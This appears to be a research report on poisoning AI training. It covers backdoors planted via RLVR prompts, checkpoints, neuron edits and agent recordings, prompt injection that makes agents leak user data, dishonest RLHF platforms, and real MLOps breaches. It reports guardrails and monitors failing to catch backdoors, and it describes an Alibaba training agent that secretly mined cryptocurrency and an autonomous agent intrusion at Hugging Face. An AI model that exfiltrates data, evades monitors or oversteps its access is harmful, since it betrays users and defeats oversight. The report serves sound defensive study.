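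A more worrying result came from training a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked for the cheating. Some developers use such instructions to stop cheating from spreading to normal use. After training on those examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate remained at about 4.5%, so a test that used only normal instructions would have missed the increase.

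Clarke and colleagues tested the effect only on two small language models and an image classifier, and nearly always trained just a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights in the German experiment, the backdoor usually vanished later in training. The clean data also had to resemble the poison, since general instruction data produced no German answers.

The experiments mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, so they do not show that clean feedback strengthens a backdoor already inside a downloaded model. They are relevant to a team that combines a purchased dataset with its own. A trial model trained on the purchased data alone could appear safe when a model trained on the mixture is not, so the test has to use the same combination of data as the final model.

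### Poisoned checkpoints and edited weights

A downloaded checkpoint carries the effects of all its earlier training, usually without the data that would explain them. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code or carry out other malicious actions. They treat these as supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through something the victim obtains from others. A team that fine-tunes a coding model therefore has to check both the checkpoint it starts from and the data it adds.

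An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) was enough to do this in a capable agent. Pogorelec reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

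A complete and honest account of a model's training data would not let the team downloading it rule out tampering, because someone could have changed the weights after training ended. Scanners may find some altered models. A digital signature can show that a file is the one its publisher signed, but it will be just as valid if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

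## Automatic graders, practice environments and recorded agent behaviour

A team that starts from someone else's model may add very little human feedback. Much post-training now relies on RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, and developers also train agents in simulated tasks or on recordings of earlier agents. A dishonest annotator has little influence over such training, but these methods still use outside material, some of which an attacker may control.

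### Scoring a group of answers

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code against tests. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

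$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the rewards for all the answers to that prompt.

Suppose the prompt is a question about how much rent a tenant pays over 14 months at $950 a month, and one of four answers gives the correct total, $13,300. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If three answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have had no effect on training.

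Training applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. If the one correct answer also contains a line of advertising, the model becomes more likely to produce the advertising as well as the arithmetic. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) traces the attacks it studies to this feature.

A developer using RLVR therefore has several inputs to protect. Prompts and reference answers often come from public datasets. The checker is software, which may contain errors or unauthorised changes. Agents practise in environments where other people may control the web pages and tools, or learn from recordings that other people supplied. An agent with network access can also get information from computers the developer does not run.

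### When the checker is wrong

A checker can accept an answer that fails the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites a case in which the checker tested only whether responses labelled the given examples correctly, so it rewarded responses that exploited this gap. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers degraded an exact checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version, while the exact checker scored the same answers in the background. One over-lenient version lowered the model's true reward in every repetition, significantly in most, and another lenient version, built differently, did more damage.

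Some researchers had reported that RLVR tolerates errors well, even with 40% of rewards flipped at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this because real checkers follow fixed rules, so their mistakes are not random, and because one supposedly noisy dataset behind the earlier claims contained correct annotations. These studies concern faulty checkers rather than sabotage, and as with preference labels, tolerance of random errors is little evidence of tolerance of deliberate ones.

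### A backdoor from prompts alone

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether an attacker can poison this kind of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses a rule-based check and no external preference labels. But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor in GRPO-trained models by adding prompts to the training data, without changing the checker.

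GRPO has no preference labels for an attacker to flip, but the developer still needs prompts, and an attacker can poison those. Each of Guo and colleagues' poisoned records combined a harmful request with an ordinary problem that had a correct reference answer. The researchers worded the records so that a model that refused the request would usually lose the reward for the problem too. The checker worked as designed and looked only at the answer to the problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning* is right about preference pairs, but goes too far in concluding that GRPO gives an attacker no way to corrupt alignment training.

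The attack used 200 poisoned records in datasets of about 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems, or roughly 2% on average. The attacker needed no access to the model or the training code. Guo and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 60% to 76% of harmful requests. Without it, they behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean problems and solved about as many problems.

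Part of this effect comes from the trigger text, a long set of instructions. On three benchmarks, an unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 18% to 31% of harmful requests when they came with those instructions. After poisoned training, the range was 59% to 72%. The poisoning therefore had a large effect, but smaller than the average 73% loss of safety reported in the paper's abstract.

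Four defences applied to the finished models reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. Two of them, designed for backdoors, worked much better against a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they cut that backdoor's success rate from 79% to 24–29%, but cut the RLVR backdoor's only from 69% to 57–61%. Guo and colleagues think reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do, whereas supervised fine-tuning creates a shallower association that is easier to break.

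Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger's length is a weakness, because it makes the poisoned prompts easier to detect. None of the four defences screened the training prompts, so it is unknown how well such screening would work. The method has also produced only one kind of backdoor, a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

### Answers supplied by strangers

*Sequential Data Poisoning* assumes that the developer trusts the computers that run the training. Some projects instead spread the work among independent participants, who each generate answers and share them with the rest. GRPO suits this arrangement because participants need to exchange only text. Blagoev and colleagues tested a setup in which 25% of the participants were malicious. The attackers submitted answers that passed the checker but included extra content, and the honest participants trained their own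 models on the pooled answers.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds. They also tested two defences. In the first, each participant runs incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any that contain a token outside the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter judge model checks each answer and cancels its reward if it detects anything wrong or irrelevant.

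| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest participants' models | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Use of an attacker's code library | In just over half of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False piece of arithmetic | In about 90% of relevant answers | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it |
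| Needlessly long answers | More than doubled the length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check missed the false arithmetic because the wrong digit was probably among the model's 50 most likely tokens. It missed the long answers because the attackers had generated them with the model itself and submitted the longest correct ones. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task, since long honest and malicious answers can look the same.

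The judge also rejected a quarter of honest, high-quality solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge rejected only 4% of them, but it accepted 37% of answers containing the irrelevant phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller judge. When each model under training acted as its own judge, it ended up accepting everything. The attackers did not try to evade either defence, so both may work less well against someone who knows which one is in use.

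The risk also depends on how participants divide the work. When they all answered the same prompts, the phrase attack failed if only a very small share of participants were malicious, because honest answers competed with the poisoned ones in each group of answers to a prompt. The arithmetic attack remained effective with fewer malicious participants when each participant chose its own prompts and wrote every answer to them, because no honest answers competed with the attacker's.

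A stricter check would establish which model wrote an answer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which validators use short cryptographic sketches of the model's internal activity to check that each answer came from the correct checkpoint. This should exclude answers written by hand or by an altered model. A participant could probably still generate many genuine answers and submit the worst. To prevent that, Blagoev and colleagues propose fixing in advance the random choices used in generation, so that others can reproduce each answer exactly.

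### Recorded agents and altered web pages

Developers often teach agents by example. They let a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks, record what it saw and did at each step, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three threat models, or assumptions about what an attacker controls:

- A data supplier adds poisoned recordings to the training set.
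- A model publisher releases a base model that already contains a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings.
- Someone alters a web page or tool that the teacher uses, so that the teacher performs the malicious action and the recording preserves it. This attacker never needs access to the dataset.

In each case the attacker wanted the trained agent to send confidential user information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to help customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The table shows how often the trained agents leaked data. Most of the results are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

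| What the attacker controlled | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Some recordings | 97% (100 added to 4,000) | 99% (454 added to 45,000) |
| The base model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| A tool or web page | 100% (200 of 4,000) | 92% (1,242 of 54,000) |

The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean recordings, so the poisoning did not show in their task scores. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, but the share of tasks with leaks jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned recordings to 97% with 100. On WebArena, the smallest number that had any effect was 225. Larger models were no safer on τ-Bench, where a 32-billion-parameter model leaked data in nearly every task when 5% of the recordings were poisoned.

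The base-model result needs more caution. Boisvert and colleagues planted that backdoor by poisoning 50% of the τ-Bench data and 25% of the WebArena data, which may have made it unusually durable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested later fine-tuning on a wide range of backdoored agents and found more varied outcomes, from complete erasure to full persistence.

In the third threat model, the altered page or tool contained instructions addressed to the agent, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers used the same instructions as the trigger when they tested the trained agent. Prompt injection can work on an agent with no backdoor, so they also measured its effect before fine-tuning the agent on the recordings. The instructions succeeded in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, and in 100% and 92% afterwards. On WebArena,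 the poisoned recordings had passed through two AI filtering steps meant to keep only sensible ones.

### Why screening and detectors fell short

Boisvert and colleagues screened the recordings with four guardrail models, which look for harmful content in text. In each cell below, the first number is the share of poisoned recordings the guardrail caught, and the second is the share of clean recordings it wrongly flagged.

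| Guardrail | Supplied recordings, τ-Bench | Supplied recordings, WebArena | Altered tool, τ-Bench | Altered page, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

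Most of these detectors found almost nothing, because sending data to a web address is normal for an agent, and whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the benign τ-Bench recordings because customer-service conversations naturally contain addresses and card numbers.

AprielGuard did much better on the altered web pages, where the recordings contained visible instructions to the agent. Boisvert and colleagues argue that enough poison would still get through. At a 69.3% detection rate, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in the supplied-recordings test. But 380 is below the 454 that gave near-certain success, and they did not retrain an agent on the filtered data, so the guardrail might have weakened the attack considerably.

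Guardrails that monitored the agent as it worked were also of little use. Larger general-purpose models gave mixed results when judging the agent's actions. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every malicious action with no false alarms, while the full GPT-5 detected only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini detected none and wrongly flagged 89% of benign actions.

Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights on the backdoored base model. It compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions in which they changed. It then measures how strongly normal tasks activate those directions and flags any task outside that range. The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of honest τ-Bench tasks and all honest WebArena tasks, so it barely separated attacks from honest use. They attribute this to the data used to define the normal range. For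 τ-Bench, these were mostly general tool-use examples, which made ordinary airline requests look suspicious. A developer with more representative clean data might get better results.

### An outside computer that supplies the right answers

All the agents in *Malice in Agentland* learned by supervised fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would preserve the backdoors or even reinforce them, because an agent that completes its task earns the full reward even if it also leaks data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a planted command survived clean RLVR, which gives some support to the idea that backdoors would persist. As for reinforcement, the amplification that Lai and colleagues observed came from the reward itself.

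Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of passing the user's question to an attacker's server. They then ran GRPO with clean prompts and an uncompromised checker. Because the server returned correct answers, an answer that used it tended to score higher than the others in its group and gain a positive advantage. The Qwen model made no calls to the server during the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it called the server on nearly every training prompt. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the rate of server calls reached about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

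Each call reveals the question to the attacker, and the server's replies can carry extra content. When the replies to Qwen included a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, the brand's share of mentions in answers to new questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation but still sent the questions to the server.

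For the attack to work, the attacker must plant the habit before reinforcement learning begins, and the training environment must allow outside connections. A model given a weaker dose of poison did not develop the habit even after 600 steps. The server also held the answers to every training and test question, which a real attacker could arrange only if the developer used public datasets.

Reading transcripts did not reliably expose the calls. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, none of which contained a call to the server. With the best of several prompts, an AI auditor raised 22 flags, one of which was correct. Lai and colleagues recommend monitoring how models use tools during and after reinforcement learning. Network logs may reveal such activity better than transcripts do. Lai and colleagues cite a case with no attacker, in which an agent that Alibaba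 was training opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Firewall alerts revealed the activity, which the company's training monitors had missed.

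## Attacks on training software and data suppliers

An intruder can also reach training data through the software that handles it. The developer usually did not write this software, and some of it runs at companies the developer has hired. Intruders broke into several such systems between 2023 and 2026. In the cases below, they stole information or computing power, but no victim or investigator has shown that they altered training data.

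### What each tool can change

MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the industry term for connecting these tools into a pipeline. A typical pipeline includes a labelling tool, a scheduler, an experiment tracker and a model registry.

A labelling tool shows annotators a prompt with its answers and stores their choices in a database. Someone who can write to the database could later reverse those choices, and someone who can change the tool's code could decide which annotators see which pairs of answers. Unlike a dishonest annotator, an intruder could alter everyone's labels, and Wu's experiment suggests that the annotators might not notice.

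A scheduler decides which computer in a cluster (a group of linked machines) runs which job, so it must be able to start programs on all of them. Someone who can submit jobs can therefore run their own programs alongside the training. Unless the team has set up further barriers, those programs can read and change whatever the training job can, which may include the preference data, the code that computes rewards and partly trained checkpoints.

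An experiment tracker records the data, settings and scores of each training run. Teams use it to compare runs and, as *Towards Secure MLOps* describes, to return to an earlier version when performance drops. An attacker who altered these records, even without changing any model, could lead a team to release the wrong one or mislead investigators about which data went into which model.

A model registry stores finished checkpoints and marks the ones approved for use. In the process the survey describes, a model must pass automatic tests and a manual review before release. Someone with write access to the registry could replace the file after approval, and users would then receive an untested model. The effect would be much like that of downloading a poisoned checkpoint, except that the team would believe the model was its own.

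These tools also store passwords for one another, so an intruder with read-only access to one may be able to write to another. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites a case at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, where a single misconfiguration exposed credentials that gave access to its private code.

### A dishonest training platform

Some teams outsource RLHF to a platform that takes their preference data, trains a reward model and returns an adjusted language model. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested what a dishonest platform could do by altering only the data on subjects its operator cares about. In this scenario, the operator controls all the software and sees every record. The customer wants a model that produces less hate speech, but the platform identifies the preference pairs that concern hate speech and flips the labels on some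 or all of them.

The experiment used 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF. The researchers' own classifier labeled about a quarter of them as containing hate speech. The researchers trained two small reward models, based on DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured how often each picked the preferred answer on HH-RLHF's test pairs.

| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
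|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | about 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | about 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | about 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | about 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

With a quarter of the hate-speech labels flipped, accuracy fell by only one or two points, a drop a customer could easily attribute to chance. GPT-2's accuracy didn't fall steadily as more labels were flipped. Overall accuracy can hide a large change on one subject. If a quarter of the test pairs also concerned hate speech, a reward model that had learned the opposite preference on that subject would still score about 58% overall. By that rough measure, flipping all the hate-speech labels moved DistilBERT most of the way to a complete reversal and GPT-2 less than halfway.

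Entezami and Naseh also compared the scores that honest and poisoned reward models gave to 1,284 texts related to hate speech. The poisoned models generally gave higher scores, which the researchers interpret as a greater tendency to encourage such text. This is weak evidence, because a reward model that scored every text two points higher would still rank answers in the same order.

The next stage gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers scored all the results with the same unpoisoned reward model. They used PPO to train three GPT-2 language models, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, with each of the reward models. The language models trained on poisoned rewards tended to write answers that scored lower, especially when the platform had flipped all the hate-speech labels. Entezami and Naseh report a visible shift even when it had flipped a quarter of them. The pattern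 varied between models, and they published the spread of scores instead of the share of answers containing hate speech, so the practical harm is hard to judge.

The untampered reward model used as the judge was right on only about two-thirds of test pairs, and no people rated the answers. All the models were tiny by current standards, and each language model was trained for a single pass over the data. Entezami and Naseh also expect the effect to depend on how much of the dataset concerns the chosen subject, but they did not test a share smaller than a quarter, which is already large.

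An operator with this much control could also alter the finished model directly, but the experiment shows a form of sabotage that stays hidden in most uses. The platform flips labels only on sensitive subjects, so a customer who tests it on a dataset about cooking will find nothing wrong. The customer's own copy of the data also stays intact because the flips happen after the upload. The customer might detect the tampering by training a second reward model elsewhere on the same data and comparing the two on sensitive subjects.

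Entezami and Naseh built their own dishonest platform and did not accuse any existing one. They point out that an attacker could also modify open-source RLHF software, and that users had downloaded one such library, TRL, more than 8 million times by January 2025.

### Hijacked Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source scheduler that many AI teams use to spread work across a cluster. By default, anyone who can reach a Ray server over the network can submit jobs to it without a password. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes a campaign that exploited this from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers targeted organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other fields. They mined cryptocurrency on the victims' graphics processors and stole password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords).

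*Towards Secure MLOps* puts the value of the data taken at more than $1 billion. MITRE's entry contains no such estimate, so the figure deserves little weight.

The security company Oligo, which had disclosed the first campaign, reported a second in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that different attackers were using the same weakness and may have begun in September 2024. They mined cryptocurrency, installed tools for stealing data, and wrote software that spread from one exposed cluster to others. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines, often shutting down both their rivals' mining programs and the victims' legitimate work.

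Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. On 5 November, GitLab, a code-hosting site, took down the account they were using. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When they lost that account on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has a financial interest in presenting them as dangerous. Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count covers servers that an outsider could reach, whether or not anyone had hijacked them, and includes some decoys set up by security researchers. Oligo confirmed that only a portion were vulnerable or already compromised.

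Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputes that this is a flaw, arguing that a scheduler exists to run the code that users submit. It says Ray should run only on strictly controlled networks, and its guidance makes operators responsible for security: "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." On this view, a team that leaves Ray open to the internet has set it up incorrectly. MITRE and the US National Vulnerability Database still list the problem as a vulnerability.

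Because Anyscale regards the behaviour as part of the design, it has released no corrected version, so teams that only keep their software up to date remain exposed. Anyscale's advice works for teams that follow it, but the number of reachable servers suggests that many do not.

Anyone who can run programs on a training cluster can often do much more harm than mining cryptocurrency. The ShadowRay attackers had the kind of access needed to alter preference data or rewards. Mining gave them money immediately, and the most powerful processors they found rented for $3 to $4 an hour. On some hijacked clusters, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden program was using them. An intruder may control what a monitoring tool reports if it runs on the compromised system, so teams trying to detect tampering need at least one check that runs elsewhere.

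### The MLflow flaw of August 2026

NIST's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail*, published on 17 August 2026, is the official record of a flaw in MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker with a model registry. An attacker without a password could make an MLflow server send requests to other systems inside its owner's network, and could read the replies. These systems included the internal services that give cloud servers their settings and, often, temporary credentials. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw.

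Two days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms. MITRE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), also links to CISA's listing. These notices do not name victims or describe what the attackers took or changed.

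According to NIST, the flaw let an attacker read information but not directly change experiment records or stored models. An attacker who obtained credentials could have gone further, as IBM's X-Force group had shown on other platforms. A team that ran an exposed server in August therefore has to install the new version, replace any passwords and keys the server could reach, and check what anyone did with them in the meantime.

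### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from any computer that installed it, and sent them to a server that LiteLLM did not control.

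LiteLLM's developers believe the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner they ran automatically on their own code. An earlier attack on Trivy had given the intruders stolen credentials, which they appear to have used to publish under a LiteLLM maintainer's account. They bypassed the project's normal release process and did not alter its public source code, so inspecting that code would not have revealed the attack.

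Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says it was about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, when the first version appeared. NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to English health organisations, reported that PyPI did not quarantine them until 13:38, about three hours after the upload. Programmers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, which at an even rate is roughly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 400,000 in three hours, although many of these would have been for older, safe versions. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's written account of a meeting with users, that the company and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

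Some victims had LiteLLM only because other AI software installs it automatically. Teams that had fixed the exact version of each package they used were unaffected, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which also fixes its package versions. However, teams that fix versions also miss security corrections until they update them.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation company. It then checked its recent releases against the public source code and found the earlier versions clean. On 30 March it published a new version through a rebuilt release system and began signing its container images so that users can verify their origin.

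### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, one of the companies that installed the malicious code, sells training data to AI laboratories. It recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce examples and judgments for training. Its customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 1 April, the company acknowledged that it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack, as Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

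By then Lapsus$, a hacking group known for extortion, had claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The group also published samples, which appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim.

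The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) broke the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Those numbers come from the hackers and court filings. It is also unclear who broke in. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, which may have been working with Lapsus$. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* also said the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, although another group had claimed the breach.

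Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation on 25 June. It confirmed that the attack had exposed sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and it found no sign that anyone had used it for fraud. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was also "very limited", because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Employees' data were unaffected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, offered free credit monitoring.

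Mercor did not confirm that four terabytes of data were stolen, that its source code was taken or that any customer's training methods were exposed. It also did not say how many people were affected, though one lawsuit puts the number at more than 40,000. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counted at least seven class actions by late April, some of which also concern how Mercor monitored its contractors. Mercor denies the allegations.

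#### How the customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely within days of the announcement. It later ended the relationship after a security review, as Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated. According to Benzinga, which cited Wired, a spokesperson said the breach had not affected OpenAI's user data, while the company was still examining whether its proprietary training data had leaked. Anthropic made no public comment in the first days. The Next Web understood that Google was assessing the extent of the breach.

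In June Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the preceding months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab. Later reporting fits the rest of the claim. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of the previous year. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots).

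A supplier that serves several competing laboratories is an attractive target for altering data as well as for stealing them. Mercor's explanation of why customers lost so little suggests one protection, which is to have experts enter their work directly into the customer's platform. An intruder at the supplier then has fewer finished records to change. The supplier still recruits and instructs the experts, so this arrangement does not protect against dishonest recruits or altered instructions.

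Stolen information could also make later poisoning easier. According to the press reports, the thieves may have obtained customers' labelling rules and criteria for selecting data. An attacker who knew these could better predict which false records would pass the customer's checks. Of the attacks on DPO that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested, the one that needed the fewest poisoned records required a clean copy of the whole dataset, which few outsiders could get without a theft of this kind.

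### Whether anyone altered training data

Hugging Face runs the largest public registry of open models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that began when someone submitted a malicious dataset. Processing the dataset caused one of the company's servers to run hostile code, and the intrusion then spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

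The intrusion gave access to some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. A longer report followed later in July. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised change to its code and no sign that the machines it examined had written to its databases. Dubach rightly calls these findings bounded, since they cover only the machines and logs that investigators examined and don't show that the intruder was unable to make changes.

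The table lists what victims, investigators or official records have shown about each incident. "Hijacked computing" means that attackers used a victim's machines for their own work, such as cryptocurrency mining.

| Incident | Theft | Hijacked computing | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Yes: password hashes and other secrets | Yes | Not shown |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Attackers installed tools for it | Yes | Not shown |
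| MLflow flaw, August 2026 | Possible, but no details published | No details published | Not shown |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes: the code was built to steal credentials, and Mercor confirmed a resulting breach | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Yes: some experts' personal information, with much more claimed by hackers | Not shown | Not shown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes: access to internal datasets and credentials | Not shown beyond the intrusion itself | No evidence found in public models or datasets |

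Only Hugging Face reported looking for altered data or models. For the other incidents, "not shown" may mean either that nobody changed anything or that nobody checked. Mercor's findings cover whose information the attackers obtained, and the company has not said whether it compared its stored labels with earlier copies. Signed records and strict access controls would make that comparison much easier.

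The only direct claim of deliberate poisoning outside a laboratory is weak. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* (2026), an anonymous account, describes planting a backdoor in a public dataset that people downloaded 2,400 times in six months. Nobody has verified the account, and its writer does not know whether anyone trained a model on the dataset.

The motives of known attackers partly explain why theft and cryptocurrency mining dominate the record. Both bring in money quickly, whereas a poisoned model benefits the attacker only if the developer trains on the altered data, the effect survives later training, and the attacker can then make use of it. Theft and mining are also the easiest attacks to discover, because extortionists announce what they have stolen and miners cause heavy processor use and large bills. A few hundred reversed labels produce no such signs. Even the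 accidental scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, went unnoticed for months, and far fewer people read a private preference dataset.

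## Recording and proving where training data came from

A company that suspects an intruder of altering its labels needs a reliable earlier copy to compare them with, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of one, which takes little computing power to create. Cryptography can also tie a record to the person or program that produced it and preserve the history of what others later did to it. Engineers call this history the data's provenance.

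### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. To check a file, a developer recalculates its digest and compares it with one saved earlier. The saved digest must be stored where an attacker cannot change it, because someone who can replace both the file and its digest can make an altered file pass the check.

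One digest for a whole dataset shows that something changed but not what. A Merkle tree, one of several constructions that Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry*, solves this by hashing each record separately and then hashing the digests in pairs until one is left. For four records with digests $d_1$ to $d_4$, the last digest, or root, is

$$R = h\big(h(d_1, d_2),\; h(d_3, d_4)\big)$$

where $h$ is the hash function. For the 42,500 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, the tree has 16 levels above the records. After a change to one pair, the developer recalculates 17 digests instead of all of them. Comparing two versions of the tree from the root downwards leads straight to the altered pair.

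A digital signature links a digest to its signer. The signer uses a private key to create the signature from the digest and publishes a corresponding public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature matches the digest. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, ties each signature to an online login and records it in a public log.

Such a log is append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot quietly change old ones. A simple version chains the entries together:

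$$L_i = h(L_{i-1}, d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the digest of the newest record and $L_{i-1}$ is the previous value of the log. If someone deletes or edits entry 500, every later value changes. However, the log's operator could recalculate the chain after a change, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent value.

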